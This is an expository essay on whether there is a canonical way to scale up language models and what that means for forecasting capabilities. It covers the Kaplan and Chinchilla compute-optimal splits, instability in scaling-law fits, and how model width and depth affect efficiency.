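# Whether there is a canonical way to scale up an AI model, and what follows for forecasting its capabilities

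## What it means to scale up a model, and what would make one way canonical

Scaling up a machine learning model means increasing what goes into it to get a more capable one. Many things can be increased, including the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from, and the computation it uses for each answer. Forecasters often treat "scale" as a single quantity anyway. This is justified only if some way of scaling up is canonical, meaning that there is a reason other than habit to choose it over the others.

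### How a language model is built and trained

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jason Wei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, uses the example "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to" in his lecture *Scaling paradigms for large language models*. The model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, from "aardvark" to "zucchini", and it does better the closer the probability of the actual next word is to 1. The loss, which measures the shortfall, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text, so lower is better.

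The model computes those probabilities through a long calculation on the input text, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, often billions of them. They start out random. At each step of training, the model predicts a token, and the training algorithm computes the loss and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe training as a search through an enormous landscape of parameter settings for one where the loss is low. Developers then measure the loss on text they kept out of training, since a model could do well on its training text by memorising it.

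Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through them. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), extra width gives each layer more capacity, while extra depth adds processing steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the parameter count of a standard transformer at about 12 × depth × width². Doubling the depth therefore doubles the count, while doubling the width quadruples it, and models of very different shapes can be nearly the same size. For example, a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 has about 1.3 billion parameters, and one with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion.

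Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token, Kaplan and colleagues count two operations per parameter to make the prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about twice as many again to work out the adjustments. That makes six per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens needs roughly

C ≈ 6ND.

One billion parameters and 20 billion tokens cost 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. So do four billion parameters and five billion tokens.

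Learning to predict text in this way is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a whole answer and a score for that answer is used to adjust the model's parameters. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reinforcement learning provides far less signal per token because it scores only the finished chain of reasoning, whereas pre-training scores every token. A trained model also uses computation each time someone runs it. This test-time compute rises if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a task, can change what a system achieves without changing the model's parameters.

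### One curve through many inputs

Wei defines scaling as a situation in which you "move along a continuous axis and expect sustained improvement". In his sketch, the vertical axis is capability and the horizontal axis is "something", usually compute, data or model size. Scaling appealed to researchers because, as Wei points out, it offers reliable improvement to anyone who can pay for it, whereas each earlier improvement required ingenuity on a new axis. But the definition doesn't specify which axis to move along, how the other inputs change along the way, or what counts as improvement in a system with many abilities. Later in the same lecture, Wei adds a second axis, which is how long the model can think before it answers.

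Let x = (x₁, …, xₘ) be the list of all inputs that affect a model's capabilities, such as parameters, tokens, width, depth, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Let f(x) be the list of resulting capabilities, such as scores on translation, algebra and programming. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this set-up. It predicts a score from several quantities that vary at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps, inference steps and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training).

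A forecast that plots a single curve of capability against scale covers only the inputs along one scaling path x(s), a rule that sets every input in x for each value of a single variable s. The forecast plots f(x(s)), and a different path will in general give a different curve. Every path gives the same curve only if f depends on x through a single number c(x), such as compute or loss, so that f(x) = h(c(x)). If two lists of inputs had the same c but different capabilities, a path through one and a path through the other, both using c as the scale variable, would give curves that differ at that value of c.

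Compute does not meet this condition even when the only "capability" in question is the loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to trained models, that relates loss or test scores to inputs. The most widely used one, which Caballero and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues, became popular through Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study, usually called Chinchilla after its model:

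L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

Here E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. For a fixed budget 6ND, the loss depends on how compute is split between parameters and data, because A/Nᵃ is large when the model is too small and B/Dᵇ is large when there is too little text. The split also matters as the budget grows. If a developer spends all the additional compute on parameters and keeps D fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/Dᵇ, but if both N and D grow, it keeps falling towards E. Kaplan and colleagues observed the same pattern in their runs. Loss improved predictably when model size and data grew together, with an eightfold larger model requiring roughly five times the data, and returns diminished when either was held fixed.

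An extrapolation can also fail because of a setting that nobody thought of as part of the scaling path. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Luke Metz trained simple image classifiers of increasing width with one fixed learning rate. The loss fell along a straight line against the logarithm of width for more than two orders of magnitude. When he increased the width by a little over one more order of magnitude, the network did far worse than the line predicted. Metz then ran 432 trials (12 widths, 12 learning rates and three random starts for each combination) and found that the best learning rate shrinks as the network widens. With a smaller rate, the wide network came close to the original prediction. The straight line had held only while the fixed rate was about right. Metz asks whether depth, initialisation or numerical precision might cause the next extrapolation to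 fail in the same way.

Evidence from language models is more reassuring on this narrow point. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random hyperparameter settings at several model sizes. They found that 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. Settings therefore seem to matter less as models grow. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues increased parameters and data together, whereas Metz increased only width. They also saw no scaling law when they tried only four settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. The smooth curve therefore describes the best-tuned models at each size, and following those models is already one particular way to scale up.

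This concern seems to have arisen separately in machine learning, forecasting and philosophy. Metz's post is perhaps the most explicit version from machine learning. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys more than 50 studies and concludes that scaling laws do not always carry over between architectures and training strategies. In forecasting and policy, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that a shift from scaling pre-training compute to scaling inference compute may have profound effects on how governments can govern AI. In philosophy, *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge as loss falls. It considers only the weak hypothesis testable, because proponents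 of the strong one do not commit themselves in advance to which abilities will appear and when. Sussmilch's personal essay *What is Scaling?* complains more generally that the word "scaling" covers bigger models, more chips, more data and better efficiency, each with its own theory of what drives progress.

### Two senses of "canonical"

A path is canonical by optimality if it does best once the goal, the budget and the permitted methods are fixed. The formula above supplies an example. With low loss as the goal and C as the budget, calculus picks out one split between parameters and data: N should grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)), and the removable part of the loss then falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). These best splits, one for each budget, form the compute-optimal frontier. (Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed badly about where it lies.)

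Path independence is a different property, defined by the condition f(x) = h(c(x)). Under this condition, capabilities depend on a single summary number, c(x), and not on how a developer reached it. No path needs to be singled out, because all paths to the same value of c(x) lead to the same capabilities.

A company can have a best way to grow without path independence. Suppose the owner of a bakery doubles her budget and wants as many loaves a day as possible. Some mix of ovens, bakers and flour is best for that, but another bakery with the same budget may not be able to make the same things. It may have hired a pastry cook and can now deliver wedding cakes, and a customer couldn't tell this from the size of its budget. If the first owner decides she wants cakes too, her best mix changes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, who wrote the governance report, similarly compares pre-training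 to paying for an employee's schooling, and inference to giving that employee more time on the job. Few managers would expect a graduate with an hour and a school-leaver with a month to succeed at the same tasks.

Path independence has serious support in a restricted form. Lourie and colleagues take as a working assumption that, for a fixed set of pre-training data, capabilities depend on pre-training loss alone. They base this on experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who varied size, hyperparameters, architecture and tokenizer. They also check it on a few easy tests with two architectures of their own, and all the points fall on a common trend. Because the assumption concerns loss rather than compute, the path still determines how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, and so when anyone can reach it, but not which capabilities come with that loss. Lourie and colleagues add that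 the correspondence breaks when the data changes. This is a large exception because developers change their data all the time.

Two models with the same overall score could still have very different abilities. Wei writes next-word accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracies on many implicit tasks, with made-up weights of 0.005 for knowledge and 0.0001 for mathematics. With those weights, a gain of one percentage point in knowledge exactly offsets a loss of fifty points in mathematics. Experiments would have to show whether training on the same text ever produces two models with the same score but such different abilities.

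If every model lay on one line along which all abilities rise together, then of any two models, one would be at least as good as the other at everything. Wei remarks that it is hard to call one language model strictly better than another, which suggests that finished models do not lie on such a line. But finished models also differ in their data and later training, so his remark does not refute the restricted claim.

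Given path independence, a forecaster only has to predict the summary number and can ignore the developers' choices. Given only a best path, the forecaster must also assume that developers will follow it, with the same goal and methods as the people who calculated it. That assumption was already doubtful in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues noted that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was compute-efficient, because of hardware constraints. If neither property holds, a forecast applies only to the path it is based on, which the forecaster has to specify.

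### Three questions about bigger models

People who talk about "the next, bigger model" may be asking one of three questions. The first is what a given model would become if someone enlarged it, which in the notation above concerns f along a stated path from a particular x. The second is what developers will build next, which concerns the x they will choose. The third is what is possible at a given budget, which concerns every f(x) whose cost fits that budget and need not have a single best answer when there are several capabilities.

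In the essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram considers what enlarging a mind would do, and suggests that the gain might lie in being able to hold more in mind. The best use of a budget is a separate question, as a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, illustrates. Gwern predicted that no later dense transformer (one that uses all its parameters on every token) would have more parameters than PaLM, then Google's giant language model, because the Chinchilla results implied that such models had been trained on too little data for their size. Gwern used this finding about the best use of a budget to guess what developers would do, but did not estimate what a PaLM ten times the size could do.

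People can easily confuse predicting the effect of scaling up a model with predicting what future models will be able to do. In an autumn 2024 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker begins with scaling laws, which predict how a model will behave if its compute or size doubles, and within a few sentences concludes that they can tell us how competent next year's models will be. That follows only if developers keep scaling models along the path researchers used to fit the law, and if the law's measure of performance is a good stand-in for competence.

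Developers may well leave that path. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). If he is right, the next important input may not yet be on anybody's list x, and a curve fitted to the old inputs will be based on data in which that input was always zero.

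## Experiments on dividing compute between model size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Researchers' advice on how to do this changed sharply between 2020 and 2022.

### Two rules for spending more compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a dataset of up to 23 billion tokens. They concluded that, as compute C increases, the best parameter count grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27. They also found that large models reach a given loss after fewer tokens than small ones. They therefore advised training very large models on a modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss levels off. Most of the extra text would go into larger batches (a batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters), and the number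 of adjustments would grow only as C^0.03.

The field largely followed their advice. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same amount. The 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on only 270 billion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models were much too large for their data. They had trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute.

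For a 1,000-fold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule calls for about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann's rule calls for increasing both about 32-fold. Tokens per parameter therefore fall about 24-fold under Kaplan's rule but stay at around 20 under Hoffmann's.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. The most direct was to fix a compute budget and train models of many sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens to keep compute equal. As model size increases, the final loss falls and then rises, and the size with the lowest loss is the best for that budget. They did this for nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes, which gave N an exponent of 0.49. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute from a large set of training curves gave 0.50, and fitting a formula to all the final losses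 gave 0.46.

They then tested the rule on the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a budget nearly 200 times larger than the largest of the nine. The rule implied that the best model for that budget would be about a quarter of Gopher's size and would be trained on about four times as much text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where it scored 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. Chinchilla also uses about a quarter as much compute as Gopher to process each token.

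Chinchilla's better performance than Gopher is unusually good evidence for a scaling law, because the prediction came before the training run and extrapolated far beyond the data it was based on. The result shows that Gopher was too large for its data, but comparing two models can't locate the optimum. Hoffmann's formula-fitting method had projected an optimal size of 40 billion parameters for the same compute budget, and the comparison doesn't show whether a model of that size would have outperformed Chinchilla.

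### Deriving the best split

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted is the one from the previous section:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

They attribute E to the fact that text is not fully predictable.

To find the best split, fix the budget C = 6ND, so that D = C/(6N), and substitute:

L(N) = E + A/Nᵃ + B(6N/C)ᵇ.

A larger N shrinks the second term but enlarges the third, because it leaves less compute for data. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

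aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ.

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Anywhere else, the developer could do better by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N* = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D* = (1/G)(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)).

If a and b are equal, both inputs grow as the square root of compute. If they differ, the input with the larger exponent should grow more slowly, because its term in the loss shrinks faster and needs less extra input to keep pace with the other. This is why Kaplan's advice favours parameters even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, data lowers the loss faster than parameters do in Kaplan's fits. In the formula from which Kaplan and colleagues derived their split, the exponent for training steps is ten times the exponent for model size (0.76 against 0.076), so the number of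 steps barely needs to increase.

### An example with 1,000 times more compute

The constants differ from study to study. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to a grid of its own training runs at Meta and obtained E = 1.75, A = 500, a = 0.34, B = 710 and b = 0.31. With those values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.64 and is close to the compute-optimal frontier. The table gives the predicted loss after a thousandfold increase in compute along four paths.

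| What grows | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 2.64 |
| Parameters alone | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 0.02 | 2.25 |
| Tokens alone | 1 billion | 20 trillion | 20,000 | 2.24 |
| Both, by Kaplan's exponents | 155 billion | 129 billion | 0.8 | 2.08 |
| Both equally | 32 billion | 632 billion | 20 | 2.04 |

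Growing parameters alone and growing tokens alone lead to nearly the same loss, but the resulting models could hardly be less alike. One has a trillion parameters and has read relatively little, and the other is a thousand times smaller and has read a thousand times more. They cost the same to train, but the large one costs about 1,000 times more per token to run. (Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities is a separate experimental question.)

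Both also waste a lot of compute. With these constants, the removable part of the loss falls roughly as C^−0.16 along the frontier, so balanced growth would reach a loss of 2.24 with about 40 times the original compute instead of 1,000 times. Following Kaplan's exponents wastes much less, since balanced growth would reach the same loss of 2.08 with a little under half as much compute.

Close to the optimum, a wrong split raises the loss even less. For the thousandfold budget, these constants put the best split at about 29 billion parameters and 690 billion tokens. A model twice that size, trained on half the tokens, would have a loss less than 0.01 higher. The best split is hard to measure partly because quite different models near it have almost the same loss, so small disturbances in the measurements can move the apparent minimum a long way.

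The constants come from a grid of runs with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The table's figures for the four larger models are extrapolations, because each model falls outside at least one of these ranges. The lopsided models are especially far outside, with about 200 times more parameters or 63 times more tokens than any run in the grid.

### Why the two teams disagreed

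Both teams trained many transformers and fitted power laws to the results, yet they disagreed. Later researchers have traced this mostly to differences in how the teams counted parameters and compute and how they trained their models.

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table, which turns each token in a model's vocabulary into a list of numbers, out of their parameter count N because doing so gave them cleaner curves. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with two layers of width 128 has about 6.4 million parameters in the table and only 0.4 million elsewhere. A model with six layers of width 4,288 has about 215 million in the table and 1.3 billion elsewhere. From the first model to the second, N grows about 3,400-fold, while the full count grows about 225-fold. N therefore overstates how fast size grows among small models. According to Videau and colleagues, Pearce and Song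 (2024) traced the disagreement to this difference in counting.

The training schedule mattered too. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually for the rest of the run, and the loss falls as the rate does. Kaplan's team planned most of its runs for the same length, about 131 billion tokens including repeats. Hoffmann and colleagues object that a loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the same model would have reached if the schedule had ended there. Kaplan's team had found that the choice of schedule made little difference at convergence, but it also advised stopping training long before convergence.

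The warm-up creates a similar problem. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is the entire training run of an 80-million-parameter model. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Both problems put short runs at a disadvantage, so at small budgets they make a big model with little training look worse than it is. The estimated best size is therefore too small at those budgets and grows too steeply as the budget increases.

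Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, describe an attempt by Porian and colleagues (2024) to separate these causes. By adjusting the warm-up, learning-rate decay, parameter count and tuning of other settings, Porian's team could reproduce both Kaplan's result and Hoffmann's. This strongly supports the view that the disagreement came from procedure, though Li and colleagues caution that the fits used only 16 training runs. In their own refits, leaving the embedding table out of the compute made very little difference, but leaving it out of N substantially changed the law for Porian's models.

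When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues partially reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's study and refitted its formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they could not reproduce the published version, according to Li and colleagues. The error seems to be in Hoffmann's fit and not in the general rule, because Videau and colleagues report that the same replication reaffirmed the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter.

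### How stable the answer is

If such details could mislead one careful team, they could mislead others. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 fitted a quantitative law, but only 19 provided analysis code. Most of those that specified how many data points they used had fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

They then fitted their own scaling laws to three sets of runs (the reconstructed Chinchilla data, Porian's models and their own models of up to 1 billion parameters), varying one decision at a time. Nearly every decision affected the result. In the most worrying test, the fitted optimum at large budgets was below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. A team that trains its models at around 20 tokens per parameter because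 it expects the optimum to be there may therefore find it there.

The fitting procedure has a similar weakness, because the computer searches for the best constants from an initial guess and can settle on a set that fits better than nearby sets but is not the best overall. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that began from Hoffmann's published constants ended almost exactly where it began, although a wider search found constants that fitted the data better. Fits using Kaplan's formula did worse, consistently implying that the optimal amount of data was a single data point. These refits may somewhat exaggerate the instability, because many used only the final loss of each run, and including losses from partway through training often made the results more consistent.

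Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, identify a mathematical reason for part of this. Some studies train all their models at one ratio, D = kN. Substituting this into the formula gives

L = E + A/Nᵃ + (B/kᵇ)/Nᵇ.

If a and b are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/kᵃ)/Nᵃ. The data then determine only the sum in brackets, so any A and B that give this sum fit equally well. If the exponents are close but not equal, researchers can in principle separate the two terms, but their estimates will be extremely sensitive to noise. They can use such runs to predict the loss of a larger model at the same ratio, but learn very little about other ratios. In the notation of the previous section, measurements along one path x(s) determine f(x(s)) and leave f unknown elsewhere.

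Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to compare two experimental designs. One used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with twelve dataset sizes in a grid. Laws fitted to the grid predicted held-out losses better than laws fitted to the fixed-ratio runs in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On text from Wikipedia, one pair of fits implied that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.36 (fixed ratios) and as C^0.68 (grid). With the same corpus and training recipe, the exponent was therefore below or above Hoffmann's one half depending on which runs were used in the fit.

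The higher figure does not show that Kaplan was right. The fit behind it put E at zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly. The models also had only 5 million to 77 million parameters, and the advantage of the grid did not clearly carry over to other people's training runs. On ten public collections of runs, grid-like selections did better in only half of the comparisons at the threshold that Kricheli's team uses to screen designs. Hoffmann's design, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, comfortably passes that screen, but 13 of the 24 published designs that the team could check fail it.

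Videau and colleagues question the formula itself. In Hoffmann's formula, extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much data the model sees. They estimated this effect directly from 404 published runs, a collection called Farseer, and found that extra parameters help more when there is more data. Their alternative adds one constant:

L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ.

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula, and with k below 1 the two inputs reinforce each other. On their own grid and on Farseer, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest held-out runs on their own grid, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The corresponding error on Farseer fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas predicted about equally well.

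For the thousandfold example, the new formula with Videau's constants again predicts a loss of 2.64 at the starting point. Growing parameters alone now lowers the predicted loss to about 2.44, growing tokens alone to about 2.26, and growing both equally to about 1.88. These figures are rough because the published constants are rounded. The near-tie between the two lopsided models therefore came largely from the earlier formula. Balanced growth still does best, by a larger margin than before.

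With the other constants fixed, the outer exponent k does not change the best split, because the split that minimises the expression in brackets also minimises its k-th power. But fitting the new formula gives different values of A, B, a and b, which do change the best split. *Skaling* puts the resulting difference in tokens per parameter at 100-fold for frontier budgets, but the figures in its appendix show a smaller one. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Hoffmann's formula fitted to Farseer gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula and two estimates that assume no formula give 20 to 40, a difference of a little over tenfold. This budget is also nearly 5,000 times the largest one in the main Farseer grid. Even whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute is uncertain, since it falls on Farseer and rises on Videau's own grid.

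### A real optimum that is difficult to locate

A defender of the compute-optimal frontier can accept all of this and still argue that, for a given architecture, body of text and training method, some split of the budget gives the lowest loss, whether or not anyone has found it. Hoffmann's valleys are direct measurements of such minima and don't depend on the formula that Videau's team criticises. Porian's team could explain the largest disagreement by correcting procedures, as one would expect if the dispute were about measurement. On this view, the exponents are uncertain as any measured quantity is, and better experiments will narrow them down.

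Evidence from particle physics supports this. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) trained transformers to classify simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size change with the length of training, then set both accordingly in each run. It again found that model size and data should each grow nearly as the square root of compute. Simulated jets are very different from Hoffmann's text data, so near-equal growth is probably not just an artefact of how one team measured language models. The paper also found that, below a certain amount of data, the loss tells us little about scaling at high compute, which is a reason to be wary of exponents from very small experiments.

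The optimum still depends on the set-up. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction in which the best ratio moves depends on the data and the architecture, and add that the way a team tunes its runs can shift it too. Hoffmann and colleagues took the shape of the network as given, and they found a slight curvature in their frontier, so a single exponent may not hold over many orders of magnitude. The frontier is therefore canonical by optimality only for a developer who has already chosen the data, architecture and tuning method. A forecaster who applies it to another developer's models assumes that developer made the same choices.

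### When the goal or the supply of text changes

The frontier also assumes that the developer wants the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. A company with many users has to pay for running the model as well. If the model will process T tokens in use, at about two operations per parameter for each, its lifetime compute is 6ND + 2NT. Minimising this total for a chosen loss changes the balance condition to

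aA/Nᵃ = (1 + T/(3D)) × bB/Dᵇ.

As T grows, the best model becomes smaller and trains on more text. With the earlier constants, Hoffmann's formula predicts the same loss, 2.04, for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 632 billion tokens and one with 10 billion parameters trained on about 3.5 trillion. The smaller model takes about 1.8 times as much compute to train but less than a third as much to run, so it uses less compute overall after processing about 2.1 trillion tokens in use. Its 350 tokens per parameter would be far too many if the aim were to minimize training compute alone.

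Sardana and colleagues extended Hoffmann's law to account for the cost of running a model, with experiments that went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, according to Kricheli and colleagues. Small models trained on a lot of data can be very good. Sengupta and colleagues describe work by Hu and colleagues (2024) in which models of 1.2 to 2.4 billion parameters, trained with a high ratio of data to parameters and carefully chosen learning-rate schedules, rivalled models of 7 to 13 billion. The schedules contributed to this result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra data.

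A shortage of text also changes the best split between model size and data. The derivation assumes that every additional token is new, but a developer who runs out of text has to repeat it. According to Sengupta and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repetition works well for up to about 4 passes through the data, and that passes beyond about the 16th add almost nothing. If the developer in the thousandfold example had only the original 20 billion tokens, balanced growth to 632 billion would take about 32 passes, and roughly the second half of that training would add almost nothing.

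Enlarging the model instead is not clearly a solution, because the data term does not shrink and the loss cannot fall below it. Muennighoff's team found that training for more passes on limited data can be better than enlarging the model. *How to scale your HEP ML models* treats repeated data as a separate optimisation problem and predicts the best model size and length of training together. The best way to scale can therefore differ between two developers with the same compute budget, architecture and aim of low loss if one has more text.

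## Experiments on shape and architecture

Many different models fit the description "a model with ten times the parameters." A transformer with 20 layers of width 2,048 has about 1 billion parameters by the 12 × depth × width² rule. A developer could enlarge it to about 10 billion with 200 layers of the same width, 20 layers of width 6,476, or 43 layers of width 4,412. The developer could also give each layer many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for any one token, which adds parameters but very little computation. Running the same layers several times adds computation without adding parameters.

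Kaplan and colleagues found that, at a fixed parameter count, the loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. This gave researchers a reason to ignore the choice between width and depth, but a difference of a few percent can be equivalent to a lot of compute. In the thousandfold example of the previous section, a 2% difference in loss was equivalent to more than half of the compute.

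### Varying width and depth separately

Most scaling studies, and most models from industry, fall close to a single line when width is plotted against depth, so they provide little information about other shapes. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented *Gemstones*, a suite of 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters that deliberately departs from this line. The models have 11 widths, from 256 to 3,072, and 18 depths, from 3 to 80 layers. They fall into five size groups, and each of the larger groups has one model of standard shape, one wide and one deep. The team trained every model on 350 billion tokens and released over 4,000 checkpoints (copies saved during training).

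Comparing models of different shapes is fair only if each shape has a suitable learning rate, a problem Metz ran into when he widened his image classifiers. McLeish and colleagues divided a base rate by width × √depth. In short trial runs with four extreme shapes, the best learning rates differed widely without this adjustment, but with this rule one base rate suited all four.

One of Hoffmann's fitting methods, which finds the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fits a power law to those models, works poorly with the two-dimensional design. The method suits models that differ only in size, because each is the best over some range of compute, so there is a near-optimal model at every budget. When models differ in both width and depth, some are never the best at any budget, and the rest leave ranges of compute with no near-optimal model. The method divides the compute axis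 into narrow bins and selects the lowest-loss model in each, so in those ranges it selects models that are the best of those trained but not near-optimal.

McLeish and colleagues therefore replaced the bins with a lower convex hull. On a plot of every checkpoint's loss against its compute, the hull is like a string pulled tight underneath the points, touching only a few of them. The team fitted its power law to those few points alone. On the first 100 billion tokens of training, this method gave a nearly constant number of tokens per parameter, slightly higher than Hoffmann's.

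The team then repeated the fit on different selections of its data, and also with Hoffmann's formula-fitting method. The table gives the exponent with which the best parameter count grows with compute.

| Runs used in the fit | Convex hull | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints of the main runs | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
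| Separate runs with half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Separate runs that end by lowering the learning rate to zero | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.46 means using about 24 times as many parameters, and an exponent of 0.80 means using about 250 times as many. These parameter counts include the embedding table. Without it, the highest exponent is 0.97.

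The highest exponent is probably an artefact of the checkpoint selection. At 20 or 30 tokens per parameter, the optimum for even the 2-billion-parameter models is at most about 60 billion tokens. If a researcher discards every checkpoint before 120 billion tokens, all the remaining ones have been trained on too many tokens for their size, and the best one at each compute budget comes from the largest model that has just passed the cut-off. These best checkpoints hardly differ in token count, so nearly all the growth in compute comes from growth in parameters, and the exponent moves towards 1.

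The gap between 0.46 and 0.70 is harder to dismiss, because both figures come from the same checkpoints. The choice of models clearly contributes to such gaps. McLeish and colleagues matched five of their models to five of Hoffmann's by size and shape, and kept only checkpoints with similar token counts. Fitting the formula to these subsets raised the exponent for Hoffmann's data from 0.51 to 0.61 and lowered the exponent for their own from 0.70 to 0.63. Matching the samples thus removed most of the disagreement between the two studies. Five models are very few for such a fit, though they are enough by a rule of thumb that McLeish and colleagues cite from other researchers.

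### The best shape depends on the unit of cost

The deeper models in *Gemstones* generally reached a lower loss for a given number of FLOP. The models ranked in the same order on four collections of web text, only one of which the team had used for training. Average scores on multiple-choice tests followed the same pattern. Among three models with about 1 billion parameters and a similar amount of compute, accuracy was lowest with 8 layers, higher with 18 and highest with 36.

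When the team measured training in GPU-hours (hours of running time on one chip) rather than FLOP, wider models did better. To reach a given loss, the least efficient shapes needed about 50% more FLOP than the best ones, but over 200% more GPU-hours. The worst shapes were very narrow and very deep, and they did badly on both measures, so extra depth helps only up to a point.

The result for GPU-hours depends on how the team divided the work among its chips. The team split each layer across several chips, which suits wide layers, rather than assigning different layers to different chips, which might have helped the deep models. McLeish and colleagues expect that other set-ups could give a different answer, and point out that anyone can time each shape for a few steps on their own hardware and redo the fit. In the comparison by FLOP, part of the widest models' disadvantage may come from unsuitable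 training settings, because these models had sudden jumps in loss and the team had to lower the learning rate for some of them.

Two developers with the same data and the same aim of low loss could therefore reasonably choose different model shapes if one is short of compute and the other is short of time. Forecasters also need to know a model's shape to predict from a forecast in FLOP when it will be ready.

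### Architectures that do not grow alike

Width and depth have the same meaning throughout the *Gemstones* suite, whereas *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) compares models with different architectures. The team, at Google and DeepMind, trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line to each architecture's performance against FLOP. The experiments date from 2022, and several of the architectures are now mainly of historical interest.

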